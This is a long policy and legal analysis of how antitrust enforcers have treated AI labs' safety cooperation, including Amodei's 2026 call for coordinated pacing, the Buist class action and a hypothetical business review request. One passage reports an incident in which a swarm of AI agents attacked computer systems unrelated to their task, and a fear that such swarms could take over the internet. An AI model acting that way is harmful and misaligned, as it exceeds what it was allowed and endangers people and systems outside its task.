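Some commenters focused on the general framework rather than on AI or new safe harbours. In *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute urges the agencies to preserve the main themes of the 2000 guidelines while updating them for newer cases and research. It also asks them to clarify how they apply the rule of reason and when they will accept a restriction as part of a legitimate joint project. Clearer advice on that last point would help labs that want to attach a limit on releases to a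 testing programme.

### How long new guidelines might take

The FTC held five hearings on joint ventures in June and July 1997, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and the agencies published the previous guidelines in April 2000, 33 months after the last hearing. At the same pace, guidelines based on comments from May 2026 would appear in February 2029, just after the next president takes office.

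The agencies may well issue new guidelines faster this time, because they can start from the old text and commenters largely agree that it was valuable. But a later administration could easily withdraw the new guidelines, as happened with the last ones. Until they are issued, AI developers have the court decisions, the 2014 cybersecurity statement and the DOJ's recent offer to resume business reviews.

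## What did enforcers say about AI companies working together before 2026?

Before 2026, the heads of the main competition authorities said very little about AI companies cooperating on safety. They mostly worried that a few large technology companies would take control of AI. When safety came up, they tended to treat it as another agency's job or as a possible excuse for limiting competition. Their best-known document on AI, a joint statement from July 2024, doesn't contain the word "safety".

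### The joint statement of July 2024

Four officials signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024) on July 23, 2024: Margrethe Vestager for the European Commission, Sarah Cardell for the CMA, Jonathan Kanter for the DOJ and Lina Khan for the FTC. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which companies build other products.) They listed three main risks to competition:

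- **Control of key inputs.** A few companies could exploit their hold over specialised chips, computing power, data and expert staff.
- **Entrenched market power.** Companies that already dominate digital markets could use their control over distribution to fend off AI rivals or to dominate AI as well.
- **Arrangements among key players.** Major firms could use partnerships and investments to "undermine or coopt competitive threats".

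They also set out three principles. Fair dealing means powerful firms don't use tactics that shut others out. Interoperability means AI products and their inputs can work together. Choice means customers can pick among different products without getting locked in, and authorities look closely at established companies' investments in newcomers.

The third risk is the most relevant to safety cooperation. The officials were probably thinking of deals such as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but they also referred to "other connections between firms", which is broad enough to cover two labs testing each other's unreleased models. They accepted that some of these arrangements may be harmless but did not explain how to tell which.

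They also warned that algorithms could help competitors "share competitively sensitive information, fix prices, or collude on other terms". This warning is about companies in any industry using software to collude, such as landlords who set rents with the same program. It can't easily be read as a warning against AI developers discussing dangerous flaws in their models. But all four authorities regard the exchange of sensitive information as a possible violation, and test results for an unreleased model are sensitive information.

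### No position on safety

The officials came closest to discussing safety in a sentence on interoperability, where they promised to look closely at any claim that interoperability requires "sacrifices to privacy and security". They presumably had in mind a company that gives security as its reason for keeping rivals' products from working with its own. The sentence would apply fairly directly if the leading labs agreed to stop selling smaller developers access to their best models because some customers had misused them. It has little to do with two labs testing each other's models, since that would exclude nobody.

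The officials neither approved nor condemned joint testing, shared warnings, common safety standards or an agreed pause. Anthropic had already been asking for clarity on such cooperation since at least 2023, and two weeks before the joint statement, Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) called for oversight that encourages safety collaboration "without enabling anticompetitive alliances". The officials probably left the subject out because they were writing about the deals they were already examining. No lab appears to have shown them a specific plan for safety cooperation.

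Lawyers who cite the 2014 US policy statement on cyber threats would find nothing comparable in the one from 2024.

The joint statement also has no legal force. The signatories wrote that their laws differ and that their decisions would "always remain sovereign and independent". In the Department of Justice's press release, *Leaders of Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, European Commission and U.K. Competition*, the four enforcers pledge only to use their existing powers. The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that they announced no specific enforcement action, though the firm expected closer scrutiny of AI. In a note to its own press release, the CMA added that signing the statement did not change its merger reviews of three AI partnerships, including Amazon's with Anthropic.

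A company therefore can't rely on the joint statement as it could on an opinion from the FTC's commissioners. The statement is also less useful than ordinary guidelines because it contains no test or market-share limit that a company could apply to its own plan.

### Khan and Kanter on existing law

Khan's usual message was that AI companies get no special treatment. In a November 2023 speech at Stanford, she said there was "no exemption" from the antitrust laws and promised not to let companies use claims of innovation as cover for breaking them, according to SIEPR's *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*. In April 2024 she said the same about the laws against collusion and price fixing, as Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants* reports.

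Khan was only describing the law in these remarks, though they can sound like a refusal to let labs cooperate. As head of the FTC, she couldn't have granted an exemption, and much safety cooperation probably doesn't need one. At Stanford, she was mainly concerned about large companies' control of the cloud services and chips that AI startups depend on.

Kanter was equally brief about safety when he opened a workshop on competition in AI, held by the DOJ and Stanford on May 30, 2024. In his speech, published as *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, he mentioned "ongoing debates" about AI's effect on safety and security, then moved on to markets. He also said that rivals who combine to set prices are acting in concert even if an algorithm helps them do it.

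The workshop's guests said more about safety. David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that large technology companies were using "safety-ism" to steer regulation in their own favour. Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, thought common terms and testing methods could "create a level playing field". Shankar Ponnekanti of TrustLab, a company that helps platforms deal with harmful content, asked whether the government could help smaller companies start working together on protections they can't afford alone.

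The Department of Justice's *Promoting Competition in AI*, a summary of the workshop, contains a disclaimer that guests' views aren't necessarily those of the Antitrust Division. The questions the Division listed for further study are a better guide to its own interests. After a panel on creators' rights, it asked what antitrust safeguards collective licensing would need. After the panel on safety standards, it asked whether small businesses should get different treatment and how standards could support innovation, but it didn't ask what safeguards joint safety work would need.

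In June 2024, Mintz reported that the FTC would handle competition concerns about major software companies in AI, while the DOJ would investigate a large chip maker. The FTC's experience with those software companies might give it a good claim to handle an AI developer's request for guidance, even if the developer would prefer a business review letter from the DOJ.

### The CMA's answer on safety

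The CMA said more about safety in public than the other signatories did. In September 2023, it proposed seven principles for the market in foundation models. By April 2024, it had merged flexibility into choice, leaving six: access to key inputs, diversity of models, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The transparency principle includes giving customers the right information about a model's risks and limitations, so labs could cite it to argue for publishing the results of joint tests.

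Cardell presented the principles in Washington on April 11, 2024, in *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase on AI*. Asked afterwards about consumer protection, safety and security, Cardell said that safety and security were "outside our direct remit". But she added that having several models, with appropriate safeguards, helps to limit the damage when something goes wrong, and that safety standards, which the largest technology companies help to write, must not become "a blocker for innovators and challengers".

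Variety helps against some dangers, because one attack might defeat every lab if they all used the same safeguards. It helps less when a single model can cause the harm by itself, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, because each additional developer adds a chance of a mistake.

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), published the same day, calls it essential to preserve "fully independent, competing offerings" from different developers. The CMA wanted "sharp-edged competition" between the largest companies as well as from newcomers. A coordinated slowdown would be very hard to reconcile with these goals.

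Joint testing is easier to reconcile with it, depending on the terms. The CMA said it would be more concerned about a partnership if, among other things, one company gained influence over how the other develops or releases its models, particularly if the two exchange information and their incentives could align. Two labs that send each other test results do exchange information, but neither gains much influence as long as each decides for itself what to do about the results. If they agreed that a failed test would block a release, each would have some control over the other's product.

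The CMA also argued that safety and competition can support each other, because safer and more reliable models increase consumers' confidence and competition gives companies a reason to improve safety. Labs that want to cooperate often argue the opposite, that competition gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. Both can be true. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up and may switch to a better one, but they can't easily notice a small chance of a catastrophic accident, and much of the harm would fall on other people. So the CMA's argument is much stronger for everyday reliability than for the risks that worry the labs most.

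### The FTC's report on AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year later, FTC staff published a report saying that the cloud companies had gained rights to be consulted and, to varying degrees, some control over their partners, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

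The part most relevant to safety cooperation is one of the FTC's "areas to watch": the cloud companies' access to sensitive details of their partners' models, development methods, finances and customers. Google's own models compete with those of its partner Anthropic, for example, so Google might learn such details about a rival. FTC staff watching for this would very likely ask the same questions about two labs testing each other's unreleased models.

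The five commissioners voted unanimously to release the report on January 17, 2025, but the two Republicans objected to part of it. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) dissented from the section on areas to watch. He called it speculation because staff had studied only three deals in under a year and conceded that the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their report. He advised readers to skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

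Ferguson did not argue that such access is harmless. In the same statement, he warned against rushing to regulate AI but wanted the FTC to be a "vigilant competition watchman" over large technology companies. President Trump made him chairman three days later.

### New leaders in 2025

Three of the four signatories had left office by the end of February 2025. Teresa Ribera succeeded Vestager in December 2024, Ferguson replaced Khan in January, and the Senate confirmed Gail Slater in March as Kanter's permanent successor. Cardell stayed, but the British government replaced the CMA's chairman in January with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. In May it issued its growth-focused steer to the CMA.

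In the United States, an executive order of January 23, 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House published an AI Action Plan in July. The FTC later set aside a 2024 consumer protection order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The law firm Hogan Lovells saw this as a sign of a lighter approach to AI under the plan.

A lighter approach to regulation did not make officials more willing to let AI companies coordinate. In April, Slater complained that technology companies were presenting themselves as national champions too important to national security to face antitrust enforcement. PYMNTS's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of Looser Rules for AI* (2025) quotes Slater calling this "almost like an argument for a de facto exemption". Slater rejected the argument, noting that the government had kept enforcing antitrust law during the Second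 World War. In a September speech at Georgetown, Slater warned against copying China's state-backed monopolies, according to Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater’s Keynote Address* (2025).

Slater's most relevant remark on safety is in a footnote to another speech that month, *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Keynote at Fordham Competition Law Institute* (2025). In the speech, Slater said monopolists may use privacy as a pretext for keeping data to themselves. The footnote quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris in February 2025 that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

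Vance was talking about regulation and Slater about access to data, so neither addressed cooperation between labs. But a lab that asked Slater to clear a joint safety project should have expected the same question about its motives. Slater also described antitrust as a scalpel that enforcers use only after someone has broken the law, which doesn't suggest much enthusiasm for advance guidance. The Division's business review programme was inactive at the time.

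The FTC was meanwhile investigating a shared safety policy in another industry. It wanted to know whether advertising and media companies had conspired to withhold advertising from certain publishers "under the guise" of "brand safety", according to Cooley's *2026 Antitrust Outlook*. Brand safety means keeping a company's advertisements away from content that could embarrass it. In August 2025 a federal court blocked the FTC's demand for information from one target, Media Matters for America.

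The investigation is still a useful warning for labs that want to share a list of customers who have misused their models. The FTC might suspect a boycott if the labs all agreed to refuse the same customers, instead of each deciding for itself as the money transmitters did.

### Whether the 2024 statement still stands

None of the four authorities appears to have withdrawn or formally restated the joint statement. The CMA's web page for it shows no changes since publication, and a library record says cataloguers viewed the FTC's copy on May 4, 2026.

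The DOJ's press release now has a banner warning that it may be outdated. The DOJ put the same banner on Kanter's Stanford speech, so the banner looks like routine archiving of an earlier administration's material.

The FTC has been more selective. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency removed at least three posts about AI by Khan's staff, including one in favour of models that anyone can download. The joint statement stayed online, perhaps only because nobody got around to removing it.

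There is better evidence that some of the joint statement's content outlasted the people who signed it. In the Fordham speech, Slater repeated its sentence on the benefits of interoperability almost word for word, without citing it. Slater also promised to look closely at claims that privacy is an obstacle to interoperability, but left out security, which the four signatories had included.

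## How did enforcers respond when AI developers asked to slow down together?

US officials were mostly suspicious when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. The FTC chairman warned against giving AI companies an antitrust exemption, and President Trump rejected the slowdown itself. But no competition official appears to have opposed every kind of safety cooperation, and one senior US official wanted to hear more before judging it.

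### Assefi's remarks in April

The Antitrust Division was already watching the leading labs' cooperation five months before Amodei's proposal. On April 16, Omeed Assefi, then the Division's acting head, told a Washington conference that he wanted America to be a giant in AI. He also wanted to make sure that companies weren't "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", and said his team talked about this every day (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

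OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were then working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. Assefi wouldn't comment on that project, except to say that the Division monitored such things. He was open to "creative solutions" and new approaches to new problems, as long as the Division could still take action against unlawful collaborations.

A lab with a specific project to ask about could find Assefi's answer fairly encouraging. Assefi's predecessor, Gail Slater, had been much less receptive to technology companies that wanted gentler treatment because of their national importance. But Assefi was asked about protecting the labs' products, not about safety, and the Division's leadership changed about two months later.

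### What Amodei asked the government to do

Staff at the labs began calling for a slowdown before their chief executives did. In July, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They wanted the government to support a global effort to slow down automated AI development.

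In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday, September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting now. First, AI systems were starting to help build their successors, which could make them improve faster than anyone could learn to control them. Second, in a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

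He didn't want to halt development. By "pacing", he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company gives a team of outsiders much the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of the others.
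2. **Democratic coordination.** Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He thought it would help if the US government mediated the labs' discussions or at least enabled them. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

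Read literally, this request is modest and wouldn't have been enough for Amodei's own plan. Competitors don't break the law just by talking, although a court can treat their conversations as evidence of an agreement and can examine any exchange of sensitive information under the rule of reason. A waiver for conversations could remove those risks, but it wouldn't protect an agreement to limit the rate of progress, which is part of the plan's second step.

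Many people therefore understood Amodei to be asking for more than a waiver for conversations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, describes him as seeking permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development. That seems a fair reading of the essay as a whole, but it is a much broader request than the waiver, and the officials who responded mostly addressed the broader version.

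Amodei also argued in the essay that coordinated pacing would give the labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is awkward for them under antitrust law. A lab that slows down alone may indeed lose customers to its rivals. But an agreement solves that problem by stopping the rivals from competing for those customers, which is what section 1 of the Sherman Act is meant to prevent.

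### OpenAI's reply

According to Huamani, OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Altman gave a more detailed reply two days later, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but didn't think OpenAI needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

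On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, so the talks began before Amodei's essay. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping one another with safety, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports.

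Altman and Amodei may have disagreed less than this suggests. Amodei thought only some forms of coordination were legally difficult, and Altman and Lehane were talking about safety work in general. OpenAI's position is reasonable if the three companies were exchanging warnings or comparing test methods, much as airlines can share what they learn from a near miss. The talks would be much riskier if they also covered how quickly to develop new models, which is closer to airlines agreeing on how many flights to offer.

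Neither Altman nor Lehane explained in these remarks what the companies were doing together. Without those details, an enforcer couldn't easily tell whether the cooperation was harmless, and other people could assume it was harmful.

### The president's objection to a slowdown

Trump responded on Monday, September 14, in a series of social media posts, calling fears that AI could threaten humanity "a hoax". He also asked why industry leaders would want regulation that, if strong, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that he attacked Anthropic in particular.

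*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) explains that Trump opposed any slowdown, partly because he feared it would weaken the United States against China. That objection has little to do with antitrust. It applies equally to a slowdown required by Congress and one arranged privately by the companies, and better safeguards against collusion wouldn't resolve it.

His view still matters to antitrust enforcement, because an official who cleared an agreement to delay new models would risk being overruled or dismissed. A request to share warnings about cyberattacks would be easier to reconcile with Trump's position, because it needn't delay anything and might help American companies stay ahead.

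### Ferguson's objection to an exemption

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke the next day at Georgetown University. He said he was giving his personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's policy on AI. He didn't name Anthropic. Godoy calls Ferguson's remarks the first public indication of how the administration saw the request for antitrust permission.

Ferguson was most worried about companies that asked for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when they also sought an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him as doubting the companies' sincerity.

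If Congress let five large labs agree to wait a year before releasing more capable models, a sixth company could ignore the agreement, release a better model and take their customers. The five would then probably have to abandon the agreement. But if new rules also made it too expensive for the sixth company to build such a model, the five could keep selling their old models for as long as the agreement lasted, because customers would have no alternative.

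This is a good reason to be wary of the combination even if the labs are sincere, but not a strong reason to refuse every request for cooperation. A plan to exchange warnings about attacks needn't restrict anyone's products or raise the cost of entering the market. Ferguson had said in February that withdrawing the old guidance on competitor collaboration hurt businesses, so he evidently doesn't think all cooperation between rivals is suspect.

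His criticism also doesn't apply equally to all the labs. OpenAI wanted federal safety rules but didn't think it needed an exemption, while Anthropic's chief executive wanted both.

Some senators shared Ferguson's view. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude. Unlike Ferguson, Hawley would have a vote on any exemption.

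The criticism continued after the companies asked the government for a broad exemption. The headline of Law360's October 7 report on the request attributes the phrase "moat-digging" to the Trump administration. In business slang, a moat is anything that keeps competitors away from a company's customers, so the phrase essentially repeats Ferguson's objection.

By then the labs were clearly asking for more than Amodei's "narrow waiver". This made the administration's suspicion easier to justify and probably did not improve a narrower request's chances of being granted.

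### Were officials open to other cooperation?

The most open response came on September 17. According to Law360, a senior US official thought enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. This left room for the labs to describe a plan and have it judged on its details, though with no promise of approval.

Teresa Ribera, the European competition commissioner, was more sceptical on the same day. She raised the need to regulate AI companies and suggested that competition between them reduces the risk. Her argument is strong against an agreement that suspends competition, but much weaker against one that leaves each lab free to decide what to build and when to release it. She was not ruling on a particular agreement, so her remarks should not be read as the Commission's answer to a request for guidance.

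If US enforcers want to hear more, the obvious step is for the labs to request a business review. Dina Kallay had invited companies to use the procedure only two months earlier, but none of the officials who commented on the labs' proposals in September and October appears to have mentioned the procedure. Assefi hadn't mentioned it in April either.

This may only reflect the questions they were asked. Reporters wanted to know about an exemption, which a business review letter can't grant, and a slowdown, for which it is a poor fit. Still, officials missed an opportunity to discourage the labs from seeking an exemption and, in the same answer, encourage them to submit their testing plans for review. Miller, a private lawyer, made a similar point on September 22, arguing that the labs already had several routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

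Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who by then oversaw the Antitrust Division, also spoke about antitrust on September 17, defending the role of political appointees in enforcement. He said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. A lab that applies for a business review should therefore expect a technical assessment by career staff and a final decision by people who know what the president thinks about slowing down AI.

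Some members of Congress were more willing to help. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber threats, biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September, Claims Journal reported that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill, though any AI measure had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

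As Claims Journal describes it, the bill from Banks and Schiff would have legally protected sharing information about dangers, but it would not have exempted a coordinated slowdown. Banks, a Republican, supported this narrower protection while the administration opposed a broader exemption.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The subscribers' class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, followed on September 18, six days after the essay. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, and ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

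The subscribers built their case almost entirely on public statements, and Stan notes that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance, and say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that the coordination began to take shape with the employees' statement in July.

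Their theory has some support in case law. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices for some films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form an illegal conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even without a prior agreement. A published essay can be a similar invitation, because every lab knows that the others have read it.

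But the distributors did what the letter demanded, while the AI executives mostly expressed support for an idea. The subscribers would have to connect that support to a real commitment on the pace of development. Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait is weaker evidence than it appears, because he was talking about giving people confidence in AI's safety. Lehane confirmed joint work on safety, which may or may not have included limits on development.

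It would also be difficult to prove that subscribers had lost anything by September 18. Labs plan the training of new models months ahead, so any delay agreed on the 12th could hardly have made a subscription worse within a week. An injunction may therefore matter more than damages early in the case.

The subscribers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object if one company decides by itself to slow down, and they don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled its safety through private agreements. So both sides in the case can accept that AI is dangerous, but they disagree about whether competing companies should decide together how fast to develop it.

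#### How the request for a waiver became evidence

The subscribers point out that nobody granted the waiver Amodei asked for, that Congress has passed no exemption, and that no agency compelled the companies to act. They present the sequence of events as "consciousness of antitrust risk", arguing that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating and that OpenAI's decision to go ahead without a waiver shows intent.

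This inference is weak. Careful companies also ask about lawful plans, especially when a mistake could make them liable for triple damages. One company's doubts are also little evidence of another's, and Altman's position was that OpenAI didn't need an exemption for what it was doing.

The subscribers accept that companies may lobby for regulation or an exemption, probably because the Supreme Court has long protected people from antitrust liability for petitioning the government. But in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court allowed judges to admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose of other conduct and isn't unduly prejudicial. So a jury might hear about Amodei asking for a waiver, even though he couldn't be liable for asking.

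A lab that requests a business review faces less risk, provided it waits for the answer. Requesting and waiting would show that it was unsure about the law and held back until the uncertainty was resolved, while the subscribers' argument depends on companies going ahead despite their uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had apparently been working together for weeks, so they would have to ask about something new.

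*Buist* may also lead companies' lawyers to advise them to stop discussing antitrust risk in public or asking officials for clarity. That would make the companies' cooperation harder to assess without making it legally safer.

### The companies' "constitution"

On September 29, eleven days after the lawsuit, Trump and six AI companies signed an AI safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump described as a "constitution". It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

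The accord is further evidence that the administration would accept joint safety commitments from rivals as long as they didn't agree to slow down. Commitments like those in the accord carry fairly low antitrust risk, since a company can audit itself and improve its board's oversight without limiting what it sells.

The president's signature adds little legal protection, though, because companies share the government's immunity only when the government compels and supervises what they do. Trump described the companies as "self-policing" and the accord as "morally" binding. If the signatories used their meetings about the accord to agree on release dates, they couldn't plausibly claim that the government had required it.

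Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, criticised the accord on October 4. She argued that social media companies had also promised to police themselves a decade earlier, and that self-regulation by large technology companies was "a proven failure". ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that she wanted Congress to legislate, as it had for railroads, medicines and nuclear power.

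Khan, who no longer speaks for the agency, was concerned that private promises would replace law. She wasn't making an antitrust argument against labs that share test results, and a lab could address her concern by supporting legislation while it cooperates.

In September, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp described Khan as believing that the courts, the FTC and existing law could deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp replied that such enforcement comes after the harm. If it worked well enough by itself, it would be hard to explain why so many industries also have bodies that set safety standards in advance. This is one of the better arguments for letting AI companies write common standards, which they could do without agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

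Khan also told viewers to take reports of the FTC's new investigation of AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson had made clear that Trump decides what the agency does. The FTC had just confirmed that it was looking for deceptive practices and harm to consumers. An agreement between labs would be different conduct, so the investigation shouldn't automatically prevent the FTC from considering a request for an advisory opinion. But a lab under investigation would think hard before voluntarily sending the same agency a detailed account of its safety problems.

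### Amodei turns to legislation

Amodei published a second essay on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restates the second step of his plan. In September he had written about companies coordinating with each other. Now he wanted "democratic governments and industry" to govern the pace of AI together, and he outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
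- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement
- pacing of the most advanced AI

A limit set by Congress is a better answer to the antitrust problem than a waiver for conversations, because companies can safely obey it. Officials, rather than the companies that might profit from the limit, would also decide how long it lasts.

Legislation would only partly answer Ferguson's objection, because expensive rules can still keep newcomers out, and it wouldn't satisfy Trump at all. Congress could make entry easier for newcomers by applying the heaviest requirements only to developers of the most capable models.

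Amodei did address another possible suspicion, that AI companies want regulation to avoid responsibility when their products do harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. That makes his proposal less attractive to AI companies and therefore a little more credible.

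Anthropic also began to act alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company now works with embedded evaluators and that Amodei disclosed a delay in its training. The subscribers in *Buist* accept that a company may slow down by itself. But if several of the companies they sued announced similar delays, the subscribers would probably argue that those companies were carrying out the September agreement. Anthropic would be in a stronger position if its records showed that it had its own reasons for the delay and would have delayed whatever its rivals did.

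## How would a request to clear AI safety cooperation be likely to fare?

In the United States, AI developers would have a good chance of getting clearance to exchange safety test results through an independent body, and a fairly good chance of getting clearance to set a common test threshold. They would probably not get clearance to agree to hold back models that cross the threshold. No authority appears to have published an answer to such a request, so these predictions are inferences from older letters and court decisions.

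Suppose that labs A, B and C together sell 75% of the most advanced AI models, and that three smaller labs, D, E and F, sell the rest. A, B and C test their unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. They want to do three things:

- **(a) Exchange results.** Each lab sends its test results to an independent body, which passes them to the other two.
- **(b) Adopt a threshold.** A model crosses it by breaking into at least 8 of 20 simulated networks without human help.
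- **(c) Hold back models.** A lab waits 90 days before releasing any model that crosses the threshold.

The DOJ could consider all three parts because the labs haven't started any of them, but the labs should ask about (c) separately. In a combined request, the exchange would look like a way to check that everyone kept to the hold, and the threshold would look like the trigger for the hold. DOJ staff would have less reason to worry about (a) and (b) if the labs planned to go ahead with them anyway.

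### Exchanging test results

The Department of Justice wants to know who will take part in an information exchange, what it is for, and the nature, type, timeliness and specificity of the information. A plan to "share safety results" would be too vague. The labs should attach their contract with the independent body, the test instructions and a complete sample report, and name the teams that will read the reports.

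The answer may well depend on the sample report. Suppose it shows that A's new model broke into nine networks, while its last model broke into three. B would learn that A's next product is much more capable and could infer from the test date that A may launch it soon. Felstead points out that access to an unreleased model can let a rival infer such things even if nobody mentions a launch date. Andreessen Horowitz told the US agencies in its comments that exchanges of plans for future output and innovation should "remain highly suspect".

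The independent body could solve much of this problem by filtering the results. It could tell B and C how the dangerous behaviour appeared, how the testers triggered it and which safeguards failed, while withholding the model's name, its scores and the test date. But with only three labs, B would still know that a report came from A or C.

Earlier letters and opinions suggest other ways to strengthen the request:

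| Safeguard | Where an authority accepted it | How the labs could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral intermediary | The money transmitters' database, 2013 | A body with no stake in any lab holds the raw results |
| No prices or future plans | The electricity industry's exchange, 2000 | The body removes launch dates and anything that reveals them |
| Open membership | The electricity industry's exchange, 2000 | D, E and F can join on equal terms |
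| Freedom to decide | The money transmitters' database, 2013 | No lab promises to act on a report in a particular way |
| End date | The antibody makers' exchange, 2020 | The exchange stops after two years unless the labs ask again |

Open membership makes secrecy somewhat harder, because each new member could leak information. A company might also join mainly to learn about its rivals. The labs could require every member to contribute test results and meet the same security rules, as long as small developers can afford to comply.

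The labs could also notify the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead thinks the act probably covers joint work on test methods and exchanges of technical benchmarks. The act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to companies that make or perform a contract for a joint venture, so A, B and C should sign one instead of relying on an informal understanding. The act doesn't protect exchanges of price or marketing information that the project doesn't reasonably need.

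The most likely answer to (a) is a favourable letter that covers only the filtered reports. The DOJ would be going further than it did for TruSTAR, whose members reported attacks on themselves rather than flaws in their own unreleased products. It might therefore decline to clear an exchange of full scores, but it would have little reason to oppose the filtered version, since each lab could still build and sell whatever it liked.

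The FTC is less likely to issue an opinion, because its staff might have to investigate extensively to judge what three such large companies could learn from the reports.

### Agreeing on a threshold

For (b), the labs would need to disclose the tests, their evidence that eight networks is a sensible limit, who chose that limit and the rules for changing it. The DOJ would also want earlier drafts. If the limit had been six until one of C's models broke into seven networks, the labs would need a good explanation for raising it.

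The threshold of eight networks may soon be out of date. If within a year every new model can break into that many, a business review letter clearing the threshold won't be much use. The labs would do better to ask the DOJ to clear their procedure for choosing thresholds, with the first threshold as an example.

Common standards have a mixed history in antitrust law. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, quotes the Supreme Court's warning in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. In that case, makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. But the Court also said that safety standards can greatly benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure for setting them prevents bias from members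 who want to stifle competition.

Outside experts should therefore choose the threshold, and D, E and F should be able to challenge it. Otherwise A, B and C could pick a test that their models already pass, or one that only they can afford to run.

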